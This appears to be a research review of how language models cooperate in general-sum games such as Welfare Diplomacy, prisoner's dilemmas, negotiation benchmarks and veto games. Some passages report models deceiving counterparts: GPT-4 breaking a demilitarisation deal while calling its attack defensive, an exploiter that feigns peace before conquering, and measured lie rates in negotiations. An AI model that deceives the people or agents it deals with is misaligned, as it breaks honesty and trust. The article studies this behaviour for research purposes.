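Mukobi and colleagues tested whether language models could reach the peaceful, high-scoring outcomes that the theory allows, and whether a player who broke the peace could exploit the models. They used six models from 2023: GPT-4, a "base" version of GPT-4 without training from human feedback, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the results don't show how current models would play. The methods are still useful, as is knowing how they can mislead.

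### Nash welfare

*Nash welfare* measures how well a group has done by multiplying the players' payoffs. Unlike the sum, the product reflects how evenly the players share the payoffs. Two players with payoffs of 4 and 4 have the same total as two with 7 and 1, but their Nash welfare is 16 rather than 7.

For seven players,

W = u_1 × u_2 × … × u_7,

where u_i is player i's Welfare Points divided by the number of years played. Mukobi and colleagues report the seventh root of W, which is easier to interpret. If every player earns three points a year, for example, the seventh root is 3.

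The highest possible score comes from the most even split of the map, in which six players hold five centres and one holds four. If they all disband their units in the first Winter, they earn that many points every year, and the seventh root is

(5⁶ × 4)^(1/7) = 62,500^(1/7) ≈ 4.84.

The researchers programmed a set of players to do this, with Italy receiving four centres, and used the result as an upper bound for the language models.

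A sample prompt in the paper's appendix shows how far below the maximum score a peaceful game can be. It gives the position in Fall 1903, after two years of scoring.

| | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centres** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Units** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Points so far** | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

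The players have averaged 1.86 points a year, and the seventh root of their Nash welfare is 1.61. If Austria had one point fewer and England one more, the average would stay the same, but that root would rise to 1.73.

Nash welfare is based on the product of the players' scores, so it is zero if any player scores zero. A game in which six players do well and the seventh earns no points therefore gets the same Nash welfare as one in which nobody earns any.

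### Exploitability

A group can score well and still be easy to attack. *Exploitability* is how much a player or small coalition can gain by departing from a strategy that the others keep following. Let π be the strategy that all seven players normally use, and let 𝒞 be the set of coalitions that the researchers try. Their measure is

E(π, 𝒞) = max_{C ∈ 𝒞} min_{i ∈ C} [u_i(C exploits, the rest play π) − u_i(everyone plays π)].

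The expression in square brackets is what one member of a coalition gains by exploiting the others. The minimum is the smallest such gain within a coalition, and the maximum is the largest of these minimums across coalitions.

Suppose England and Turkey would gain 12 and 3 points by exploiting the others together, while France and Russia would gain 6 and 5. The smaller gains in the two pairs are 3 and 5, and exploitability is the larger of these, 5. The measure uses the smaller gain in each pair because a player has no reason to join a coalition that leaves it worse off. With a single exploiter, exploitability is the most that any of the players tested can gain alone.

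π would be a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Checking this would mean trying every possible strategy, which is infeasible in a game as large as Diplomacy, so Mukobi and colleagues built one kind of exploiter and measured how much it gained.

### How the models played against themselves

In the main experiments, the same model controlled all seven powers for ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The researchers ran five games for each condition. They could not afford more, because the prompts for most games totaled over three million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

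GPT-4 achieved the highest Nash welfare. Claude 2.0 also did better than players who chose their actions at random, but many models did no better than these players or did worse. Claude Instant 1.2 came last. Random players can score above zero because they sometimes disband units and collect points.

The weaker models' results may reflect poor play more than an unwillingness to cooperate. Llama 2 captured no extra centres, then alternated between disbanding many units and building them again. To measure basic proficiency, the researchers averaged the share of replies in a readable format, the share of orders that were legal, and the share of centres that somebody owned. They say in an appendix that all the models played with a high level of basic proficiency, but in the main text they cite the weaker models' lack of it as a reason for not testing whether larger models cooperate better.

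GPT-4 played much the same way in all five games. Its players took neutral centres, soon began disbanding units and did not rearm. They rarely tried to enter one another's territory and did not consider attacks in their private reasoning.

The GPT-4 players also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria said it planned to move towards Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria conceded at once. This avoided a damaging dispute, but a player who always concedes will do badly against one who insists. The four neutral centres in the Balkans were supposed to create a hard bargaining problem, but GPT-4 conceded so readily that the games barely tested its ability to solve one.

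The position in the table shows another weakness. In the third year of the game, six centres were still neutral. France had an army in Marseilles, next to Spain, and a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic, next to Portugal. Both centres were empty, but France had ordered both units to hold for two turns in a row and now planned to send the fleet north, away from Portugal. Capturing both centres that Fall and keeping them would have earned France up to 16 more points by 1910 without taking a centre from anyone. A group can therefore fall short of the ceiling because its members don't trust each other or because they overlook uncontested points, and the welfare score doesn't distinguish between the two.

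### Does talking help?

Welfare was much lower when the models could not send messages, and it tended to rise with the number of message rounds. Basic proficiency was about the same with and without messages, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from fewer illegal orders or unreadable replies.

Mukobi and colleagues take this as consistent with the idea that communication improves cooperation. But each extra round also gave the models another chance to reason about the position and revise their orders, which could explain some of the gain. To separate the two effects, researchers could give models the same number of rounds but replace the messages with meaningless ones.

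The wording of the prompt could also have affected the results. The researchers changed 11 parts of it, one at a time, and tested the changes mainly on Claude Instant 1.2, the cheapest model but also the weakest player. In one version they removed the advice about when to keep or disband units. In another they renamed Welfare Points "Oppression Points" and told the models that the points measured how much a power had invested in controlling its citizens. Some changes raised Claude Instant's welfare score, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused it less, but none raised it to the level of random play. The changes they also tried on larger models either made no difference or lowered welfare.

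### An exploiter that waits for the others to disarm

The researchers first tried to create an exploiter by prompting a language model to take advantage of the others. This worked poorly, so they combined GPT-4 with a program that an earlier team had trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards, to play Standard Diplomacy without messages. The combined player went through three stages:

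1. It played peacefully, as GPT-4, until the other players had only ten units left or three years had passed.
2. It switched to the trained program and began conquering centres.
3. Once an exploiter had captured more than ten centres, or two years were left, it switched back to GPT-4 to disband its units and collect points.

The researchers tested a single exploiter playing England, France, Germany, Italy or Turkey, and also tested five pairs of exploiters. They chose pairs of countries that were not neighbours, such as England and Turkey, because the trained program had not learned to coordinate with a partner and neighbours might have hindered each other.

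A single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map, but measured exploitability fell because they had to share the captured centres and the formula uses only the less successful exploiter's result. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean the models defended themselves better against two attackers.

Nash welfare was lower when GPT-4-based exploiters controlled all seven powers than when ordinary GPT-4 did. The exploiters disarmed at first, then rearmed and fought for control of the board. Exploitation worked because the victims were peaceful, just as deception worked against the trusting opponents in Cooperate to Compete.

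A test with one kind of exploiter can give only a lower bound on how exploitable a model is, because a better exploiter could have gained more. Better exploiters probably exist, since the trained program had learned to win Standard Diplomacy, not to collect Welfare Points.

Chance could have inflated the reported gains from exploiting. The researchers played only one game for each exploiter or pair, then reported the best of five results. If exploiting gained nothing on average but the results varied from game to game, the best of five would probably still show a gain. The researchers acknowledge that their error bars leave out this variation.

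Comparisons between models are also doubtful because the exploiter used GPT-4 in its peaceful stages even when its opponents used a weaker model. The experiments compared its score with what the weaker model earned in the same position, so some of the apparent gain from attacking may have come from replacing a weaker player with GPT-4.

### Why the models lost

The transcripts show GPT-4's vulnerability to exploitation more convincingly than the scores do. In one game, Germany was the exploiter and GPT-4 controlled all the other powers. By Spring 1905, Germany had captured one of England's home centres and built three new units, while England had no units left. Playing England, GPT-4 wrote approvingly in its private reasoning that all the powers, including Germany, were respecting their non-aggression pacts. France had a single unit, in Marseilles, and sent Germany a message welcoming their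 continued "peaceful coexistence". France didn't consider rebuilding its army or ask anyone for help.

By Winter, Germany had taken home centres from England and France and could build three more units. Austria noticed the aggression but disbanded its only unit. It observed that it was second to France in points and wrote: "I need to ensure that I remain competitive with them."

The prompt had told Austria not to try to get the most points, but Austria still treated its rank as part of the goal. If every player did this, the game would be much closer to zero-sum. In this case, wanting to keep up with France gave Austria another reason to disarm, since disbanding a unit earned it an extra point. If Austria had had more units and a weaker neighbour, the same wish could have led it to attack. This is one remark from one game, and Mukobi and colleagues did not analyse the models' reasoning systematically,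 so we don't know how often the models thought this way.

In another game, France and Russia exploited Germany and Turkey. French units stood next to Munich, an empty German home centre. Germany recognised that France and Russia were acting aggressively, but ordered all its units to hold to signal peace. It expected its allies to protect it if anyone attacked, but never made a plan with them. France took Munich. The next year Russia captured every Turkish centre, so Turkey could earn no more points unless it won one back. Turkey, which had disbanded all its units, concluded that it had maximised its points and was "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare".

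Mukobi and colleagues found that, across the games they examined, the models repeatedly left centres undefended against obvious attacks, disarmed next to hostile neighbours and didn't organise a joint response. The models' instructions included advice to disarm, but also a warning that they would need some military power to enforce agreements and defend themselves or their allies. The models followed the advice to disarm far more readily than they heeded the warning.

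These failures show that GPT-4's high welfare scores did not reflect equilibrium play. In the peaceful equilibria on the simplified board, players disarm together and punish anyone who attacks. GPT-4 disarmed but did not punish attackers. Unconditional peacefulness is not an equilibrium strategy in this game, because a player whose opponents will never fight back can do better by conquering them. When GPT-4 controls all seven powers, nobody attacks, so players who would retaliate can get exactly the same score as players who never would, and the difference appeared only when an exploiter was added.

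### Fewer stolen centres than in Standard Diplomacy

The researchers counted how often one player captured a centre from another, which they treat as a rough measure of behaviour that undermines cooperation. GPT-4 did this much more often in Standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy.

GPT-4 also lied in Standard Diplomacy. In one game, Russia asked Austria to withdraw its army from Galicia and leave the province as a demilitarised zone. Austria agreed, but then ordered the army into Ukraine, deeper in Russian territory, and sent a second army into Galicia. It told Russia that the move was defensive, which was how GPT-4 usually described its attacks. Even so, the researchers found far less conflict in these games than in typical games between people.

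We can't tell how much of the difference between the versions comes from the scoring rules, because the prompts also differ in other ways. The Welfare Diplomacy prompt explains the rules and goal and suggests that players with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units. The Standard Diplomacy prompt omits this passage and states no goal. It tells the model only that it is an expert playing Diplomacy, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how people play.

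The two games needed different rules but not different advice, so a fairer comparison would state the goal of each game in equally neutral terms. The researchers could have measured how much of GPT-4's peacefulness depended on the advice, because they had already written a version of the Welfare Diplomacy prompt without it.

Fewer captures would not necessarily mean better cooperation, because a player with no units can't capture anything. The count also includes centres that players hand over willingly, although the researchers saw little sign of this, and it doesn't measure whether the victims could have defended themselves.

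### A newer model, with translated messages

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* used four-year games to test whether translation errors disrupt cooperation. All seven players were copies of Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. They exchanged five rounds of messages per turn, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

In the multilingual games, England, Italy, Russia and Turkey used English, while Germany, France and Austria used German, French or Arabic. One of five other models translated messages between the two groups. The researchers also ran games with a single shared language, games without messages, and games where the messages were meaningless greetings containing random numbers.

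Nash welfare was higher with meaningful messages than with no messages or random ones. This looks like the control that was missing in 2023, but the random condition may have changed more than the messages. It is described as using the same "random policy" as Mukobi and colleagues, whose random players also chose their orders at random. If the Gemma games did the same, the low scores in that condition could come from the orders as much as from the messages. The comparison with no messages doesn't have this problem. Players submitted their orders only after all the talking ended, so they did not revise them in every round.

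Translation had little effect on overall welfare but more on coordination, which the researchers measured by counting failed orders and provinces that several units tried to occupy. In 46 cases, a translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts (correlation 0.34), but their Nash welfare was hardly any lower (correlation −0.03). These correlations across 75 games don't show that the errors caused the conflicts, because the languages and translators differed in many other ways.

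A sample position from the study suggests that Gemma 4 was better than the 2023 players at claiming free centres. Its players owned 32 of the 34 centres by the end of the first year, compared with 28 in the third year of the earlier example. Austria and Turkey had also agreed to keep their armies small and divide the Balkans, with Austria taking Serbia and Rumania and Turkey taking Bulgaria and Greece. These two positions don't show what is typical.

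The study didn't include an exploiter, so we can't tell from its welfare scores, or from GPT-4's, whether the players would have defended the peace. It also reused the 2023 instructions, including the advice to consider disbanding units. The shorter games make the two sets of results even harder to compare.

### Is exploitability the price of high welfare?

GPT-4 had the highest welfare of the six models and was also easy to exploit. This may mean that players must accept some risk of exploitation to do well together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) states this trade-off exactly as an *exploitability-welfare frontier*, the highest total payoff that players can achieve if no one player can gain more than a chosen amount, ε, by deviating. Liu and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of the payoffs, while Mukobi and colleagues use the product.

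They illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The players may coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss. A player deviates by ignoring the signal and always making the same choice.

If neither player may gain by deviating, both must defect, and their total is 0.4. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which of them defects while the other cooperates. Each then averages 0.5, for a total of 1. A player who ignores the coin and always defects gets 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, for an average of 0.6, so the gain from deviating is 0.1.

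If both always cooperate, the total rises to 1.2, but a player can then gain 0.4 by defecting. The payoffs give these points on the frontier:

| Largest gain from deviating (ε) | Highest total payoff | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.4 | Both defect |
| **0.1** | 1.0 | A coin toss decides who defects |
| **0.4** | 1.2 | Both cooperate |

The frontier is a straight line between each pair of adjacent points. The first 0.1 of exploitability raises the total by 0.6, and the next 0.3 raises it by 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove that in every game the frontier never falls as ε rises, and that each further increase in ε of the same size brings the same benefit or less.

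Some games have no trade-off between total payoff and exploitability. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by catching a stag together, and neither gains by leaving to hunt alone. They can reach the highest total payoff with zero exploitability, so the frontier is flat.

In the simplified version of Welfare Diplomacy, except in three-year games, the plan to disarm in the first year gives the highest total welfare and is also a Nash equilibrium, so high welfare doesn't require anyone to be exploitable. If the full game is similar, GPT-4 did not have to be vulnerable to score highly. Players who were just as peaceful, but ready to rearm together against an attacker, could have had the same welfare with less risk.

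That comparison covers only players who deviate alone. For coalitions, Liu and colleagues average the members' gains, assuming that members can share what they win. In the earlier example, England and Turkey would gain an average of 7.5 points and France and Russia 5.5, so England and Turkey are the more dangerous pair by the average, and France and Russia by the minimum. The minimum fits Welfare Diplomacy better in one respect, because players can't transfer points to compensate a partner. But Liu and colleagues show that finding the strategies that minimise this measure is computationally intractable even in some small games.

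The frontier is also intractable to compute in many large games, so researchers are unlikely to calculate it exactly for the full Diplomacy map. They could still compare models by plotting each model's welfare against how much a range of exploiters can gain from it. A model that retaliated against attackers and then made peace should stand out on the plot, because it would match GPT-4's welfare among peaceful players and lose much less to an exploiter.

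## Other general-sum games for testing language models

A low score in Welfare Diplomacy can come from distrust or from poor play, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers have also built smaller general-sum games, which make it easier to find out why cooperation fails.

Some tests use *matrix games*, in which every player makes one choice and a table gives the payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets such games in stories about the dangers of AI. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds rules that can make cooperation rational for selfish players.

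Other general-sum games involve bargaining. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of simulated markets in which models buy and sell. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares models with business students, and *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) studies groups of three in which any member can block a deal.

The loosest format is the Concordia contest's, a competition for cooperative agents held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

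| Game | Length | How players act | Agreements | Players | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Welfare Diplomacy** | Usually ten game years | Messages and military orders | Non-binding | Seven | Proved only for simplified boards |
| **GT-HarmBench** | One choice | A choice at the end of a story | None in the basic test | Two | Known |
| **CoopEval** | One choice, or many rounds | Bare moves | Binding with mediators and contracts | Two or three | Known |
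| **AgenticPay** | Up to 20 rounds of talks | Conversation and written offers | Binding once both sides accept | Two or more | Not given, but the best joint result is known |
| **PieArena** | Up to six rounds of talks | Conversation | Binding once both sides accept | Two | Not given, but the best joint result is known |
| **Ali's veto games** | One request, one offer, one vote | Choices from a menu | Binding if all vote yes | Three | Easy to work out |
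| **Concordia contest** | Several scenes | Free text | Mostly non-binding | Varies | Known only for parts |

### One choice instead of a long game

Cobben and colleagues started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve a strategic problem between several parties and wrote stories that turn them into two-player games. One story is a prisoner's dilemma described without numbers. A defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision. Each state does best if it alone speeds up deployment and worst if it alone limits the weapons, but both prefer mutual limits to an arms race.

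GT-HarmBench has 1,535 such stories. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves, and Cobben and colleagues counted how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff:

- 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma
- 47 per cent in Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which
- 57 per cent in the Stag Hunt
- 77 per cent in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and both suffer badly if neither does
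- 80 per cent in Coordination, where the players only need to choose the same option
- 100 per cent in No Conflict, a check in which nobody has a reason to choose badly.

The figure across all the stories is 61 per cent, but the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

Testing each game separately helps researchers distinguish between reasons for not cooperating, which a long game would combine in one score. Only fear should keep players from cooperating in a Stag Hunt, whereas greed also tempts them to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in 85 per cent of the Stag Hunts and 18 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, roughly what we would expect from a capable player who cares only about its own payoff. GPT-5.2 reached it in 31 per cent of the Stag Hunts and 59 per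 cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. It often cooperated when defecting would have given it a higher payoff, but often failed to cooperate when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium.

The stories affect the results. Given only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with no story, the models played the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time. Adding numbers to the stories also made most models play more selfishly. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often.

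This makes a cooperative choice hard to interpret. A model that limits autonomous weapons may do so to help the rival state or to protect the people those weapons could kill, who are not players in the game. A game presented only as numbers has no bystanders, but a model may recognise it as a textbook problem and give the textbook answer.

A single choice also leaves out most of what makes cooperation difficult in Diplomacy. The minister can't ask the rival what it intends to do, check whether it has kept its word, or respond if it hasn't.

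### Do models with stronger reasoning cooperate less?

CoopEval uses bare payoffs and tells each model to maximise its own points. The prompts avoid the names of the games and label the actions with codes, so that models are less likely to recall a standard answer. There are four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0.
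- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price, and the other earns $2 less. Both do well at $5, but each has a reason to undercut the other until they reach $2.
- **Trust game.** An investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples the money, and its owner decides whether to share it equally, without knowing what the investor chose. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does.
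- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of their own point.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They matched every combination of models three times. The results are on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

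With no extra rules, the average score was 0.07. The newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time but contributed to the public good in only about a fifth of cases.

The CoopEval results don't show that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. The paper's abstract makes that claim, but it refers to earlier work by other researchers. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.09 with reasoning and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error, and the Qwen3 model also defected although it is not a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which could have spread the same habits.

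Defection was also the right choice for a player who wanted only points and played just one round. Two of the same models cooperated much more often in GT-HarmBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 75 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma stories and GPT-5.2 in 59 per cent. A model's rate of cooperation in a single-round dilemma is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the task.

### Adding repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

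Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. The chance of another round is always 80 per cent.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of those whom the partner played against.
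- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players agree to pay one another depending on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 1.5 points. A lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, and a lone cooperator's rises from 0 to 1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

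The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

| Added rule | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
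| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. With no extra rules, users abandon the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediators or contracts, they abandon the models that cooperate badly, so the remaining ones do almost as well as possible. The simulation reuses scores from the games already played, so it can't show whether models would change their behaviour as the population changed.

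In theory, repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain complete cooperation among selfish players. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players would be willing to carry out their threats. Take repetition in the trust game, where the temptation is greatest. The owner can get 20 once by keeping everything and then 4 in every later round, or 10 in every round by sharing. With a chance δ of another round, sharing is at least as good if

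10 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.625.

The actual chance of 0.8 is comfortably higher. The differences between these rules therefore reflect how well the models used them. This would be much harder to conclude in a game whose equilibria are unknown. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under every rule, so a model that expected the others to defect could defect without making a mistake.

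Reputation worked poorly because the models did not reward good behaviour. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Extra information about the partner's earlier partners made things worse, although in theory it should help a player distinguish someone who exploits others from someone who only punishes exploiters.

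Mediators scored lower than contracts largely because the two weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Randomising is sensible in a zero-sum conflict such as the one between France and Italy over Marseilles, but in these games it makes cooperation less reliable.

Some deals under contracts were lopsided, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues think Claude was sometimes too generous. Contracts made cooperation safer, but they also moved points from one player to another.

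GT-HarmBench also tested mediators and contracts, but with different results. Cobben and colleagues added a description of each arrangement to the stories and gave the stories to six models. Mediators raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by only 3.

These mediators had less power than those in CoopEval. They privately recommended an action to each player, who was free to ignore it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that recommendations cannot solve a social dilemma for selfish players, because each player still does better by defecting. The improvement in the prisoner's dilemma stories therefore suggests the models tend to follow a trusted third party's advice, even against their own interest.

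In Chicken, contracts and messages made outcomes worse. An assurance that the other side will cooperate, which makes it safe to cooperate in a Stag Hunt, can make it safe to be aggressive in Chicken. Models told that the other side would give way often refused to do so themselves, and the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

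Repetition is the CoopEval rule closest to Welfare Diplomacy, because nobody outside the game enforces anything. But in CoopEval's repeated games, retaliation takes a single move and everyone can see who defected. In Welfare Diplomacy, players have to recognise an attack, rebuild their armies and agree on who will fight, and GPT-4 failed at this. Mediators and contracts leave players even less to enforce themselves. Games with these rules can test whether models can design and accept a good agreement, but not whether they can maintain one that anyone is free to break.

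### Dividing a fixed amount and enlarging it

Suppose a phone is worth $500 to a buyer and costs the seller $400. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the price determines how they split the $100 gain. Bargaining over that split is called *distributive* bargaining. Suppose next-day delivery is also worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $10. Adding it to the deal raises the total gain to $120, and with a suitable price both sides benefit. Finding such improvements is called *integrative* bargaining.

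Bargaining over price alone is general-sum, because the buyer and seller both lose their share of the $100 if they fail to agree. Zhu and colleagues call it zero-sum, which is strictly true only of the choice between one agreement and another.

In AgenticPay, the terms other than price include delivery times, return policies and the length of a lease. Let V be the product's basic value to the buyer, C its cost to the seller and p the price. If the other terms are worth b to the buyer and s to the seller, either of which may be negative, the two sides gain

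buyer: V − p + b  
seller: p − C + s  
total: V − C + b + s.

The price p cancels out of the total, so a model can haggle over it very well and still miss most of the possible gains from b and s.

Liu and colleagues ran 160 tasks with each of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models played both buyers and sellers. They ran out of time in at most about 8 per cent of tasks, but their agreements achieved on average only 57 to 67 per cent of the maximum total gain, depending on the model.

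Few agreements were both efficient and reasonably even. Claude came close to the maximum total gain in 21.2 per cent of cases, but the split was also fairly balanced in only 8.5 per cent. AgenticPay's main score multiplies the two sides' gains, much like Nash welfare, and rewards speed. The best model, Gemini, scored 42.3 out of 100. Average scores were lower still in markets with several buyers or sellers, where the models also had to choose whom to deal with.

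The instructions may have contributed to these losses. Each model was given only its own preferences and told to keep them confidential. A buyer who says that fast delivery matters more than a long returns period helps the seller design a better deal, but also reveals something the seller could charge for. Models that followed the instruction would have had to infer useful trades from each other's offers. No people played the same tasks, so it is also unclear how much of the maximum a good human negotiator would have achieved.

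### How models compare with trained negotiators

PieArena compares language models with humans on exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school. Zhu and colleagues measure how much better each side does than it would without a deal. The sum of these two gains is the *pie*, and they report its size separately from how the negotiators divide it.

In a price negotiation over a property, GPT-5 played the buyer against students who had just finished the course. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the pie and the students took 39.7 per cent. In a job negotiation over several terms, the students took 53.8 per cent and GPT-5 took 46.2 per cent over 40 sessions, a difference that could be due to chance.

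Both figures are shares of the total, so they don't measure how large the total was. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is better at dividing a fixed amount than at enlarging one. The conditions also differed, since the students did the job negotiation as a take-home assignment, right after being coached on exactly this kind of bargaining.

Another job negotiation measured the total value the two sides created. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 87 per cent of the maximum. Two copies of GPT-5 negotiating together reached 96 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 per cent. When extra prompts made the models track the other side's preferences and plan ahead, no model did significantly worse than the students. But the researchers had used the same exercise to screen out models that could not complete it reliably, so the remaining models are better at it than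 language models in general.

GPT-5's result shows that a model can find most of the available gains when it negotiates with a copy of itself. Two copies of the same model, or the seven in a game of Welfare Diplomacy, may understand each other more easily than different models would.

PieArena also suggests that fixed-sum bargaining encourages lying. Another language model judged the transcripts without knowing which models had written them. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate at 23 per cent in negotiations over several terms and 50 per cent in negotiations over price alone. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rate was 6 per cent with several terms and 47 per cent with price alone. Models that lied more than their opponents also took a slightly larger share of the pie.

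Conflict over a fixed amount may not be the only cause. Zhu and colleagues note that a negotiator with only a price to discuss tends to rely on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival offer or an urgent need for cash. The comparison also includes only one exercise about price and two with several terms. To isolate the effect of the payoffs, researchers would need to compare two negotiations in which the facts are equally easy to check but only one lets the players increase the total payoff.

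Bargaining tests like these let researchers measure missed gains exactly, which is harder in the full game of Welfare Diplomacy. But they don't test whether the parties keep their agreement. Once both sides accept, the computer calculates their payoffs, so nobody has to deliver the phone on time or wonder whether the other party will pay.

### Agreements that nobody proposes

In Ali's games, three copies of a model represent three groups, and each copy is instructed to get the most for its own group. They can choose one of four plans, including a fallback that applies if they fail to agree. One representative publicly asks for a plan, another makes the only offer, and all three vote. A single no vote blocks the offer.

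One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested** | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| **Offered** | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| **Another compromise** | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requester asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77, the requester voted no, and everyone got the fallback. A proposer who expected the others to vote in their own interests would have offered the other compromise and received 57 instead of 41.

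Ali ran 60 games like this with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. The requester asked for a mutually beneficial plan every time, but the players agreed on one in only six games. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, they agreed on one in 31 games. Across both conditions, voters approved all 37 mutually beneficial offers, and the requester rejected all 83 offers that would have hurt its group.

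The voters behaved sensibly, so the failures came from the proposer. A proposer who thought one step ahead would have earned more by offering a compromise, so greed alone doesn't explain the failures. The requester had already suggested a better deal, so a researcher who saw only the votes might have wrongly blamed it for blocking agreement. Even with the extra information, the proposer did no better than chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have picked one of them half the time.

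In an earlier set of games, Ali compared voting rules using GPT-4.1. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed in games where the groups' interests conflicted, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Majority rule therefore led players to cooperate at others' expense, as two allies do against a third player in Standard Diplomacy. Requiring unanimity prevented that harm, but the players usually reached no agreement.

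The total payoff can be misleading. In the game above, the rejected offer adds up to 181 points and the requested plan to 169, so a benchmark that rewarded the highest total would have scored the rejected offer higher, even though it hurt the requester.

Researchers can trace a missed agreement in these games to a single decision, which is rarely possible when seven players exchange messages over ten game years. The simplicity also has drawbacks, since the proposer couldn't revise its offer after a veto and the same model played every role. In Welfare Diplomacy, no single player controls the agenda, and a country that dislikes an agreement can't veto it but can refuse to disarm.

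### Unfamiliar partners

Most of the Welfare Diplomacy experiments used copies of one model, as did the main test in GT-HarmBench. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the pairs reached the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often on average. The Concordia contest made unfamiliar partners the main challenge.

Its 25 teams wrote agents without knowing exactly which situations or partners they would face in the final test. The agents described their actions in words, and a game master program decided what happened as a result. There were five kinds of setting:

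- friends choosing a pub when each has a different favourite
- merchants haggling over prices
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- workers deciding whether to strike, when a strike succeeds only if enough of them join
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

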